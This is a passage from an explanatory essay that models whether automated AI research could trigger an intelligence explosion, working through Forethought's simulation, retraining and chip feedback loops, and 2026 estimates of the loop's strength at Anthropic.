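As in Forethought's adjustment for the years before 2030, *r* falls in a straight line, by the same amount each time software doubles, and reaches zero at the limit. Acceleration ends when *r* falls to one, which happens after software has covered this share of the distance:

1 − 1/(starting value of *r*)

If *r* starts at 1.2, progress accelerates for only the first sixth of the way to the limit. If it starts at 2, acceleration lasts for half of the way, and if it starts at 3.6, for 72 per cent. These shares don't depend on the initial speed or the distance to the limit, but they would change if *r* didn't decline linearly.

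### One run by hand

Forethought's median inputs are a speed-up of 8, an *r* of 1.2 and a limit 11 orders of magnitude away. It assumes that software had recently been doubling every three months, so the first doubling after full automation takes an eighth of that, or 11.4 days. Each later doubling takes

2^(0.3 × (1/*r* − 1))

times as long as the one before. The 0.3 is the elasticity of progress with respect to labour, which is λ (0.6) multiplied by labour's share of research effort (0.5). With *r* at 1.2, the second doubling takes 96.6 per cent as long as the first.

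How far *r* falls with each doubling of software depends on how many doublings remain before the limit. The compute used to develop AI, adjusted for better software, had grown about tenfold a year, so Forethought treats 11 orders of magnitude as 11 years of AI progress. In a recent year software doubled four times, and growth in compute contributed the equivalent of four more doublings. A year of progress therefore equals eight doublings of software, and the limit is 88 doublings away. Each doubling lowers *r* by 1.2/88, or about 0.014.

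| Doubling | *r* at its start | Length in days | Days since full automation at its end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.20 | 11.4 | 11 |
| 5th | 1.15 | 10.1 | 54 |
| 10th | 1.08 | 9.0 | 100 |
| 16th | 0.995 | 8.6 | 153 |
| 25th | 0.87 | 9.7 | 233 |
| 35th | 0.74 | 15.8 | 357 |

*r* falls to one during the fifteenth doubling. The sixteenth is the fastest, so acceleration ends about five months after full automation, when progress is a third faster than at the start. By the end of the year, software has doubled about 35.5 times, or 4.4 years of AI progress at the earlier rate. If software had kept doubling every 11.4 days, it would have made 4 years of progress. At the median inputs, the feedback loop therefore adds less than half a year, and nearly all the rest comes from the initial speed-up.

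Forethought's paper also mentions a conversion of four doublings a year, which would put the limit only 44 doublings away and reduce the first year's progress to 3.2 years. On this conversion, even the most distant limit would be 64 doublings away, fewer than the 80 doublings of software needed for ten years of progress. Some of Forethought's runs do reach ten years of progress in one year, so the four doublings probably refer to effective compute, each equivalent to about two doublings of software.

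### What the simulation found

Forethought ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from its ranges. The table gives the share of runs that reached each result.

| AI progress at the 2020–2024 rate | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57 per cent | 41 per cent |
| At least 10 years | 18 per cent | 12 per cent |

Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, or from ChatGPT to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Forethought calls its model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and considers only the first significant figure meaningful. It published no formal sensitivity analysis, but varying one input at a time in the run above shows which inputs matter most. With every input at its median, the first year brings 4.4 years of progress.

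| Input | Progress in the first year at its lowest value | Progress in the first year at its highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up (2 to 32) | 1.1 years | 6.7 years |
| *r* (0.4 to 3.6) | 1.0 years | 11 years |
| Years of progress before the limit (6 to 16) | 3.4 years | 5.2 years |
| Elasticity of progress to labour (0.15 to 0.6) | 4.3 years | 4.5 years |

*r* has the largest effect, because software reaches its limit within the year when *r* is 3.6. The initial speed-up has the second largest. The distance to the limit matters less in a typical run, but it rules out the most extreme results. In 40 per cent of draws, the limit is less than ten years of progress away, so ten years of progress are impossible.

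The one-year probabilities in the simulation are close to those implied by the initial speed-up alone, without any feedback. If software kept its initial pace for a year, three years of AI progress would require a speed-up of at least 6, and ten years would require at least 20. Forethought treats every doubling between 2 and 32 as equally likely, so the chances of speed-ups that large are 60 and 17 per cent, compared with 57 and 18 per cent in the simulation. Feedback makes some runs faster and others slower, and over a year the two effects roughly cancel. Someone who expected an initial speed-up of 3 instead of 8 would therefore get a much lower probability of three years' progress in one, regardless of the evidence on *r*.

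The four-month results depend much more on feedback. At a constant pace, three years of progress in four months would require a speed-up of at least 18, which has a 21 per cent chance, and no speed-up within the range would be enough for ten years. The simulation's figures of 41 per cent for three years and 12 per cent for ten come largely from runs in which *r* starts well above one.

Forethought also concludes that AI progress, averaged over a year, won't be 30 times as fast as before unless there is a major paradigm shift. This follows from the limits Forethought chose, because thirty years of progress would take 30 orders of magnitude of improvement and the simulation allows at most 16.

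In a variant where automation speeds up research gradually over five years, the chance of three years' progress in one year is similar, at 59 per cent, but the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises from 17 to 32 per cent. Because this variant starts earlier, Forethought raised the median *r* to 1.7 and moved the limits three orders of magnitude further away. It attributes the more dramatic results to these changes.

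### The time it takes to train a new model

In the run above, software doubles ten times in the first 100 days. In 2025, developers needed about three months to train a leading model. A model that started training on the day of full automation would therefore be about ten doublings out of date when training finished. If AI researchers can improve only by being trained from scratch, the feedback loop can't run as fast as the simulation assumes.

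In its March 2025 report, Forethought replies that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If a training run takes two months and training then becomes 30 times as efficient, developers could cut the next run to a third of that time and still have a tenfold gain left for a larger model. On a logarithmic scale, about a third of the improvement goes into shortening training.

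If each training run takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, the total time is finite however many runs there are. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90 per cent as long as the last, all the runs together take 20 months. At 75 per cent, they take eight months. Progress still accelerates, but more slowly, because the gains used to shorten runs do not make the AI researchers more capable.

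Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would delay the acceleration. Suppose that without retraining, software has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, it has to double six times, because developers use one doubling to halve the training time. Acceleration therefore takes about 20 per cent longer. In the extreme case where one doubling would have been enough, retraining raises the number to two, so it slows the fastest explosions the most.

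That estimate assumes that developers have been shortening their training runs all along. If full automation comes suddenly, the first runs are still long and the delay is much longer. Forethought simulated this case with a model that trains continuously on half the available compute. The table gives the number of months until the equation reaches infinity.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
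|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

When Forethought included retraining, none of the probabilities in the August results changed by more than two percentage points. One reason the effect is so small is that developers can use longer training runs again when progress slows, which makes the slowdown milder.

Retraining could prevent an explosion if training runs stopped getting shorter. Halving the computation halves the training time only if the chips can do enough of the work in parallel, and some steps may have to be done in sequence. Keeping *r* above one might also use up all the efficiency gains, leaving none for shorter runs, as the March report acknowledges. Developers could still use post-training methods on existing models, but these would have to keep producing gains without a new underlying model.

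New models also need new data. Davidson's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) argues that early automated researchers will depend on the huge amount of human writing about current methods. No such writing will exist for the methods they invent, so they may be worse at using those than at using current ones. Improving data also gets harder once the data are better than anything human experts can produce. Still, Davidson would be surprised if these problems made an explosion take more than twice as long.

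Davidson argues that the handicap is about the same at every stage. If each step takes 50 per cent longer than it otherwise would, each can still be shorter than the one before. But if producing useful data took a growing share of the compute as AI systems got further beyond human level, the steps could stop getting shorter. He sees a greater threat in improvements that work better at larger scale. If fixed training compute halved the rate of algorithmic progress, it would also halve *r*, which he says could very plausibly block an explosion. Forethought's median *r* of 1.2 already includes a 44 per cent reduction for a similar effect.

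### Growth in steps

Training time also affects whether growth can be hyperbolic. Under the Jones law, progress is continuous, so each improvement immediately helps researchers find the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) instead models progress as a series of steps, and calls the time taken to go once around the feedback loop the generation time.

For example, suppose *A* starts at one and rises continuously at a rate of *A*^2 per month. It reaches infinity after one month. If *A* instead rises by *A*^2 in a single step at the end of each month, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. It still grows faster than exponentially, but it is finite on every date.

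Reaching infinity at a finite date requires infinitely many steps in a finite time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero, and do so fast enough. If the steps take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a month, and so on, it shrinks too slowly, and the total time grows without limit. The size of the gain at each step matters much less, since adding the same amount every time is enough.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. A developer can redesign the program around a model in seconds, but repeated redesigns would soon stop helping if the model stayed the same. New training methods take months, and new chip-making technology can take decades.

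Ord considers it plausible that the generation time will fall to some minimum while each generation still improves on the last by a constant proportion. AI progress would then start out exponential at the pace of human research, accelerate as automation shortened the generation time, settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off as software approached its limits. In Forethought's simulation, by contrast, progress starts to slow as soon as acceleration ends. The results differ because the two models use different assumptions about returns. Ord does not estimate how short the generation time could get or how long the fast exponential phase would last.

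A minimum generation time would still allow fast progress. If automation made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers make in a decade.

Even if the monthly growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, *A* would never reach infinity. Ord points out that whether growth diverges depends on all the later steps, so measurements over a limited period cannot settle the question without strong assumptions about the equation. A measured elasticity above one is still some evidence for an explosion. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

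The choice of measure can also create an apparent explosion. METR's time horizon could go to infinity if an AI system became perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks in the test. The same system could still be poor at learning from few examples or at work the test leaves out.

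## Chips, revenue and acceleration with returns below one

The threshold of one applies when the number of chips is fixed. AI companies have been adding chips quickly, and progress can speed up while the number of chips grows, even if *r* is below one. How much it speeds up depends partly on whether chips are added at a pace AI cannot change, or whether AI helps to design and pay for them.

### Chips that arrive at a fixed pace

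Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that computing power, *c*, grows at a steady rate *g* whatever they achieve. Research effort is still *c* · *A*, so it grows at the rate of the chips plus the rate of the software. The Jones law then gives, in proportional terms,

change in the growth rate of *A* = λ × (*g* + growth rate of *A*) − β × growth rate of *A*

If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate stops changing when the right side is zero:

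growth rate of *A* = λ*g* / (β − λ) = *r* · *g* / (1 − *r*)

Software growth speeds up if it is below this rate and slows down if it is above it. In both cases growth becomes exponential, so software never reaches infinity at a finite date.

If people did the research and their effort grew at *g*, software growth would instead settle at *r* · *g*. Automation therefore multiplies the long-run growth rate by 1/(1 − *r*). Epoch AI estimates *r* at 0.83 for the chess engine Stockfish. At that value, automation would make software grow 5.9 times as fast, raising its growth rate from 0.83 to 4.9 times that of the stock of chips.

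The computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, the total stock would eventually grow at the same pace, a continuous rate of 0.92 a year. Human effort growing at that rate would improve software 2.1-fold each year, while automated research would improve it 88-fold, doubling it about every eight weeks.

These figures change quickly as *r* approaches one. Software grows as fast as the chips if *r* is 0.5, and 19 times as fast if *r* is 0.95. If *r* is exactly one, the growth rate itself rises exponentially, so progress accelerates forever but doesn't reach infinity at a finite date.

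Software progress could take years to reach its long-run pace. If it starts at the human pace and λ is 0.39, as in the Stockfish data, it gets halfway there in 4.4 years, by which time the stock of chips has grown nearly 60-fold. But full automation might also speed up progress immediately. At Forethought's median assumption of an eightfold speed-up, software initially doubles every 11 days. This is faster than the long-run pace of one doubling every eight weeks, so progress would slow from the start, and the growing stock of chips would only keep it from slowing indefinitely.

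The fast exponential also lasts only as long as the growth in chips does. Ten years at 2.5x a year would multiply the stock of chips by about 9,500. If growth in chips slowed, growth in software would slow by more, because with *r* at 0.83 each percentage point off *g* eventually takes 4.9 points off the growth rate of software.

### Experiments shrink the gain

The formula assumes that thinking is the only input to research. A growing stock of chips supplies more experiments as well as more AI researchers, but experiments grow only at *g*, while AI labour grows at *g* plus the growth rate of software. If the two combine in the Cobb-Douglas way, with experiments contributing a share *p* of research effort, the long-run rate becomes

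growth rate of *A* = *r* · *g* / (1 − *r*(1 − *p*))

The table keeps *r* at 0.83 and assumes that better software does not make experiments cheaper.

| How thinking and experiments combine | Software growth as a multiple of chip growth | Yearly gain in software if chips grow 2.5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking is the only input | 4.9 | 88x |
| Cobb-Douglas, *p* = 0.4 | 1.7 | 4.5x |
| Cobb-Douglas, *p* = two-thirds | 1.1 | 2.9x |
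| Inputs limit each other (ρ below zero), eventually | 0.83 | 2.1x |

With Ho and Whitfill's compute share of two-thirds, automation makes long-run progress only 1.4 times as fast. If the inputs limit each other, research effort eventually grows no faster than the chips, and automation boosts software once without changing its long-run growth rate. The 88-fold figure is therefore the top of a wide range.

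If the stock of chips keeps growing at its past pace, Forethought's reduction of *r* for fixed hardware is mostly unnecessary. Its starting value of 1.4 would then be above the simple model's threshold, but below the threshold of 1.67 that applies when experiments supply 40 per cent of effort.

### How AI can add to its own supply of chips

So far nothing AI does affects how fast the chips arrive. There are at least two ways in which it could.

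One feedback loop runs through chips. If AI systems can help design chips, each new generation does more calculations for the same money. The same budget then pays for more AI researchers, who improve both the software and the next generation of chips. AI systems could also help make chips, by running factories with less waste or controlling the robots that build them.

In the other loop, a more capable AI system earns more revenue, which its developer can spend on chips for training, for experiments and for running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop can operate within a single company, without AI noticeably affecting the whole economy. A growing AI company can buy more chips without driving up their price much, and they consider it self-evident that such effects are already occurring. Revenue can also pay for training data, and wider use of AI produces more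 data.

The strength of the money loop depends on how much revenue rises as AI becomes more capable. If competition halves the price of AI work each time the amount of work doubles, customers get all the benefit and revenue stays the same. One company's experience can also differ from the industry's. A single company can double its chip order at the going price, but if every AI company tries to do so while chip factories are full, most of the extra money goes into higher prices.

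Economists disagree about how much AI would add to total output. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast Daron Acemoglu's view that AI will add less than 2 per cent to US output over ten years with predictions that world output could grow by more than 30 per cent a year. If Acemoglu is right, the growth in output would pay for hardly any extra chips. Potlogea and Ho also describe GATE, Epoch AI's model of the economy under AI automation, in which growth instead surges fairly easily and supports much larger investment.

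### Adding up the loops

Two feedback loops can sustain acceleration together even if each is too weak to do so alone. One possible pair is software and chip technology. If the budget for chips is constant and data centres replace old chips with new ones, the size of the AI workforce depends on the software level multiplied by the number of calculations a dollar buys.

AI systems do all of the software research, where *r* is 0.83. They also do 5 per cent of the tasks in chip research, where *r* is 5, close to Forethought's estimate for graphics processors. If the tasks combine according to a Cobb-Douglas function, a 1 per cent increase in AI labour raises the effort in chip research by 0.05 per cent. Because *r* is 5, this raises the quality of chips by 0.25 per cent.

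| A one per cent improvement in | Further improvement in software | Further improvement in chips |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.83 per cent | 0.25 per cent |
| Chips | 0.83 per cent | 0.25 per cent |

The two rows are the same because better software and better chips enlarge the same workforce. A one per cent improvement in software leads to a further 0.83 per cent improvement in software and a 0.25 per cent improvement in chips, which together enlarge the workforce by 1.08 per cent. The next round brings improvements of 0.90 and 0.27 per cent, and every later round is 8 per cent larger than the one before. With software alone, the improvements would have shrunk by 17 per cent a round, and with chips alone by 75 per cent.

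The factor of 1.08 is the table's dominant eigenvalue. One can find it for any number of sectors by starting with an improvement in one sector and repeatedly tracing the effects through the table. The mix of improvements settles into fixed proportions, and each further round then multiplies all of them by the same number, the eigenvalue. Growth is explosive if that number is greater than one. Cunningham and colleagues use a slightly different table, which records how each input affects the speed at which the others accumulate, but growth becomes explosive under the same conditions.

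Revenue can be added to the example in the same way. Suppose one per cent more AI labour raises revenue, and with it the stock of chips, by *e* per cent. The eigenvalue then rises by *e*. Even if AI did no chip research, an *e* above 0.17 would raise the eigenvalue from 0.83 to above one. The same rule applies to Erdil and colleagues' example from growth theory, where *r* and capital's share of output had to add up to more than one.

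Cunningham and colleagues likewise express their condition as a sum over three loops: one from AI to better algorithms, one in which revenue buys training compute and data, and one in which revenue buys compute for research. Progress accelerates if the total exceeds one. The second loop doesn't need better algorithms, so if it were strong enough it could cause acceleration without any contribution from AI research.

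In the extreme case, machines do all the work of making machines throughout the economy. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude that automating production in this way would dramatically affect growth even if people still did the research.

Every feedback loop adds to the total, so the combined condition is easier to meet than the one for software alone. Epoch AI wrote in 2024 that the conditions for an explosion from software alone are "considerably stronger" than those for software and hardware together. An *r* of 0.83 is weak evidence against an explosion from software alone and hardly any evidence against one from both.

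### An economy with several research sectors

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives the condition for explosive growth in a whole economy. In its model, progress in one research sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive when these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

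In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues list what a forecaster needs to know to apply the condition: labour's share of income, how quickly returns diminish in each technology, and what share of tasks AI does in each sector. Labour's share matters because it limits an existing feedback loop, in which output pays for new machines that produce more output. The loop is too weak to cause an explosion today because each extra machine adds less when the number of workers doesn't grow with it. AI strengthens the loop by letting chips do some of the work people do now, and companies can buy more chips much faster than a population can grow.

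With returns taken from earlier studies, including those of Bloom and colleagues and Ho and colleagues, having AI do just 13 per cent of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, while 8 per cent would only double the economy's long-run growth rate. Growth rises this steeply for the same reason that *r*/(1 − *r*) does as *r* approaches one. Automating a task in chip research has several times the effect of automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because the returns to chip research have been so high.

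The paper's best-known result comes from a simulation based on recent trends in AI. If AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity, meaning infinite output, within six years. The two-sector example shows why such a small share can matter. Automating 5 per cent of the tasks in a sector with returns as high as they have been for chips adds 0.25 to the total, more than enough to raise it from an *r* of 0.83 to above one.

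The simulation takes the automation as given, so six years is not a forecast of when anything will happen. It also combines tasks using a Cobb-Douglas function, which rules out weak links, or bottlenecks that would make growth trail off. The economists call this slowdown "endogenous dampening". They consider such bottlenecks important, but argue that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough, as in Tadepalli's model of AI research.

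Whether AI would take over tasks that quickly is an empirical question, and the historical record gives little reason to expect it. Jones and Tonetti found only modest growth when they extended the pattern of past automation. The 13 per cent threshold is therefore best read as a result about economies without bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues describe their findings as showing what is possible, and add that an economy only slightly above the threshold might take many decades to reach infinite output.

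### Factories, power and coordination

An eigenvalue determines whether growth explodes but not how long each round takes. A software improvement can spread to every AI researcher in days, whereas a better chip must be designed, manufactured and installed. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their main calculation partly because they expect these loops to be slower, and warn that shortages of power and capital could limit the supply of compute.

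The two-sector example can give a rough idea of the delay. Suppose that software has time to adjust fully between generations of chips. A one per cent improvement in chips then leads to 4.9 per cent better software, through the software loop alone, and so to 5.9 per cent more AI labour. That improves the next generation of chips by 1.47 per cent. Each generation's gain is almost 50 per cent larger than the last, so the gain grows tenfold in about six generations. This would take 18 years if each generation took three years, or six years if AI systems could cut that to one.

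In 2023, better AI clearly led to more chips. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a surge in demand, and the capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold that year, by Epoch AI's estimate. Growth has since fallen to 2.5x a year. It may have slowed further, but the evidence for that is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. A money loop strong enough to cause an intelligence explosion would have made the growth rate rise. Investors can speed up the loop by buying chips before the revenue arrives, as they did in 2023, but their money doesn't make factories or power stations quicker to build.

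Trammell (2026) raises a different objection in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, arguing that only so many of the AI researchers run on the extra chips could do useful work at once. The standard λ allows for duplicated work, but it still implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. In Trammell's example, a robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers it hires, because they have to find, install and test possible improvements, usually several times over.

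Better tools can raise this ceiling. An accurate simulation of the factory would let the engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents has a similar effect on AI research. The effect on progress depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises as quickly as the number of AI researchers, the usual analysis holds. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology improves, an explosion can still happen but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation speeds up progress but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely.

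Adding more chips does little to raise the ceiling, because it lets more experiments run in parallel but doesn't shorten an experiment whose steps must run in order. Faster chips can shorten such an experiment. Like Forethought, Trammell expects AI systems to be easier to coordinate than people, which could produce a large one-off jump in the number of researchers who can work together.

Nobody has measured how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, for a fixed time. The ceiling would be the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work, and repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how easily it moves. He considers the usual comparison of software growth with research effort informative but incomplete. If software has grown more slowly than effort,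 his model also rules out an explosion on fixed inputs. If it has grown faster, whether an explosion is possible depends on the ceiling.

### Three types of intelligence explosion

Forethought classifies intelligence explosions by the feedback loops that drive them. A software intelligence explosion needs only better software. An AI-technology explosion also depends on AI improving chip technology. A full-stack explosion adds chip production, with AI systems and robots expanding the factories and their supply chains.

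Each type includes the feedback loops of the one before, so the condition for acceleration gets progressively easier to meet. But Forethought expects the types that involve hardware to begin more gradually, though they could eventually become very fast.

With the numbers in the two-sector example, software progress alone fizzles, but an AI-technology explosion still happens. At first, an observer would struggle to tell this from a fizzle with no explosion to follow. After a burst of progress at full automation, software improvements would slow as the easy ones ran out, while the first chips designed with much help from AI were still in production. A slowdown in the first year or two would therefore be good evidence against a software intelligence explosion, but weak evidence against the other two types.

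## How strong the loop was measured to be in 2026

By 2026, AI systems were doing enough of the research at AI companies for economists to estimate the strength of the feedback loop long before full automation. In September, Cunningham and colleagues estimated the three factors in their condition for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration, which is that *r* · ε_R · ε_C exceeds one. They found that the loop was still too weak but seemed to be getting stronger. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. Both findings can be true because a loop that is too weak to sustain acceleration can still double the pace of progress.

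### A requirement of 15 per cent per index point

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on Epoch's Capabilities Index, where each extra point stands for the same proportional gain. They take *r* to be about 1 and ε_C, the response of capability to training efficiency, to be about 6.5. The condition then becomes

1 · ε_R · 6.5 > 1, or ε_R > 0.15

To meet the condition, a one-point gain on the index must therefore raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to it had made the company's research about 15 per cent more productive.

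An ε_C of 6.5 means that doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If *r* is one, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last, so the 4.5-point gain must at least double research effort, or the next doubling will take longer.

To estimate the actual gain, the economists compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. The newer model scores 16 points more. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit in early 2025 and, by 2026, made them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, because 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about four. The strength of the loop is then

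1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6

At that strength, *r* would have to be about 1.7 for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Elasticities strictly require logarithms throughout, which give a strength of 0.56 and a required *r* of 1.8. The calculations below use those figures. If *r* is one, researchers would have needed to become almost 12 times as productive over the 16 points, not four times, for progress to sustain its own acceleration.

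### The two inputs from past trends

The value of *r* is one because training efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year before coding agents became important. If training efficiency instead grew 10x a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, *r* would be 2.1 and the strength of the loop would be about 1.2, above the threshold.

But the 10x rate is hard to reconcile with an ε_C of 6.5. Together they imply that software alone would add 15 points a year to the index. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown 4x to 5x a year, which would add another 9 to 10 points. Yet Anthropic took more than a year to gain the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. Either software improved more slowly than 10x a year, or a given improvement added fewer points than 6.5 implies, or training compute grew more slowly than it had before.

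The two inputs therefore matter only through the number of points that software adds each year:

strength of the loop = ε_R × points a year from software / growth rate of research effort

In the original calibration, software adds about 7 points a year to the index. With a fourfold productivity gain, it would have to add nearly 13 for the loop to reach the threshold. Software's contribution to the index's growth is therefore one of the main factors in whether the loop is weak or sustains itself.

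The value of ε_C comes from comparing index scores with training compute across models. It could be wrong if better algorithms help more at larger scale. Estimates of training compute are also uncertain for models released since 2024, because companies rarely publish the figures.

### How much AI helps researchers

The third input, ε_R, has the weakest support. Cunningham and colleagues say they have "almost no evidence" for it and consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. The Decoder reports that the fourfold figure was the median answer in a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees about Mythos Preview, and that Anthropic thinks the true gain is a bit lower.

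Counts of code show a larger increase. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents, though Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In a July note, METR (2026) calculated what the eightfold figure would mean for the total productivity of a researcher who used to spend half their time coding. Productivity rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.8, if AI helps only with code, and by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. The factor would be lower still if AI writes longer code to do the same job.

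In a May survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

The table shows how much the choice matters. It spreads each gain over the same 16 index points and calculates the strength of the loop with *r* = 1.

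| Rise in research effort over 16 points | Gain per point | Strength of the loop | *r* needed for the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4x (survey of technical workers, low) | 2.1 per cent | 0.14 | 7.3 |
| 2x (survey of technical workers, high) | 4.4 per cent | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 2.8x (calculated from lines of code) | 6.6 per cent | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| 4x (survey of Anthropic staff) | 9 per cent | 0.56 | 1.8 |

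The assumption that AI gave no benefit in early 2025 matters less. If AI had already made engineers 20 per cent more productive by then, the gain per point would fall only from 9 to 8 per cent. A trial from that time found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. In a follow-up, METR (2026) warned in February that its newer estimate was probably too low, because developers who expected large gains from AI avoided taking part or held back the tasks where it would help most.

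A more serious problem is that all these figures measure people's productivity, whereas ε_R describes total research effort, which also depends on compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that research output rises less than productivity. If human labour supplies a third of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimated, making people four times as productive raises total effort only 1.6-fold, and the strength of the loop is 0.19. With Ryan Greenblatt's labour share of 0.6, the strength is 0.34. The estimate of 0.6 for the loop's strength is therefore closer to an upper bound than a central estimate, unless AI systems also add a lot of research that staff don't count as part of their own productivity.

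### Signs that the loop is getting stronger

The 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the most recent gains may have been larger. If the gain per point rose steadily from zero over the 16 points, the last point would have brought twice the average, slightly more than the condition requires. Anthropic's reported fourfold gain could therefore mean that the loop had just reached the threshold. If the true gain were twofold, the last point would have brought only a little over half the required gain under the same assumption.

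Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. They argue that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 increased research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because those early models could barely help with research. They also cite Anthropic's comparison of human researchers' decisions with Claude's. Claude models released in 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. On well-defined optimisation problems, recent models usually beat people given 8 to 40 hours, but they still fail at a majority of complex debugging problems.

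Reports from Anthropic's staff point in the same direction. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that in February 2026 the median researcher said Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. For Mythos Preview, the average reported increase was fourfold. A gain of less than 4.5 index points would meet the condition if it doubled research effort. But the reports concern individual productivity, and Todd doubts that the gains are as large as staff say.

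In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the risk, because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before automating all of it.

The gain per point could also rise suddenly. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster quoted on the blog Noahpinion, argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI went from poor to excellent within a few years. In both fields, he says, AI systems can check their answers and practise on thousands of problems. He estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person, because it would work ten times as fast and never stop. If he is right, a measurement of a weak loop could be out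 of date within a year. But many AI research ideas, unlike a proof that a computer can verify in minutes, need a large training run to check.

### A lower estimate and rising research costs

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued in September 2026 that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On the scale used here, that puts its strength at 0.1 to 0.2, roughly a sixth to a third of the figure from the fourfold gain.

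Changing just one of Cunningham and colleagues' inputs gives a similar result. Replacing the fourfold gain with the survey's low figure of 1.4x gives 0.14, about seven times too weak. Keeping the fourfold gain but letting human labour supply only a third of research effort gives 0.19, about five times too weak. This is a reconstruction from their figures, not Naam's own derivation, but it shows that estimates can differ this much with the same *r*, solely because of different assumptions about how much AI helps people and how much research depends on people's work.

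Naam relies partly on data that OpenAI published about its own research tasks. OpenAI's models succeeded without help on 86 per cent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, the longest tasks they could complete 80 per cent of the time were ones that would take a person about 15 minutes, and this limit was no higher in July than the average for the period. On METR's coding tests, by contrast, Mythos Preview completed three-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time. Naam also notes that, in Anthropic's data, Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of research tasks but completed none entirely on its own.

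This is good evidence that AI systems could not yet replace researchers, but weaker evidence about the strength of the loop, because a system can save a researcher hours even if the researcher has to correct it twice. The lack of improvement by July is more relevant, because if better models could not finish longer tasks, the loop may not have been strengthening. But the figures might also have stayed flat because staff gave better models harder tasks.

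According to Noahpinion's summary of work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, AI progress has accelerated, but each further unit of it costs more in research spending than the last. They conclude from an economic model of AI improving itself that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

Every estimate of *r* discussed here already assumes that ideas get harder to find, so rising costs are evidence against an explosion only if they rise fast enough. Spending alone is also hard to interpret, because the compute companies buy keeps getting cheaper while the wages they pay keep rising.

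### What METR found at Anthropic

All these estimates rely on public figures, most of them indirect. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data when it examined how much AI was accelerating the company's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It published its findings on 5 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR does not accept payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

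Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the report at length.

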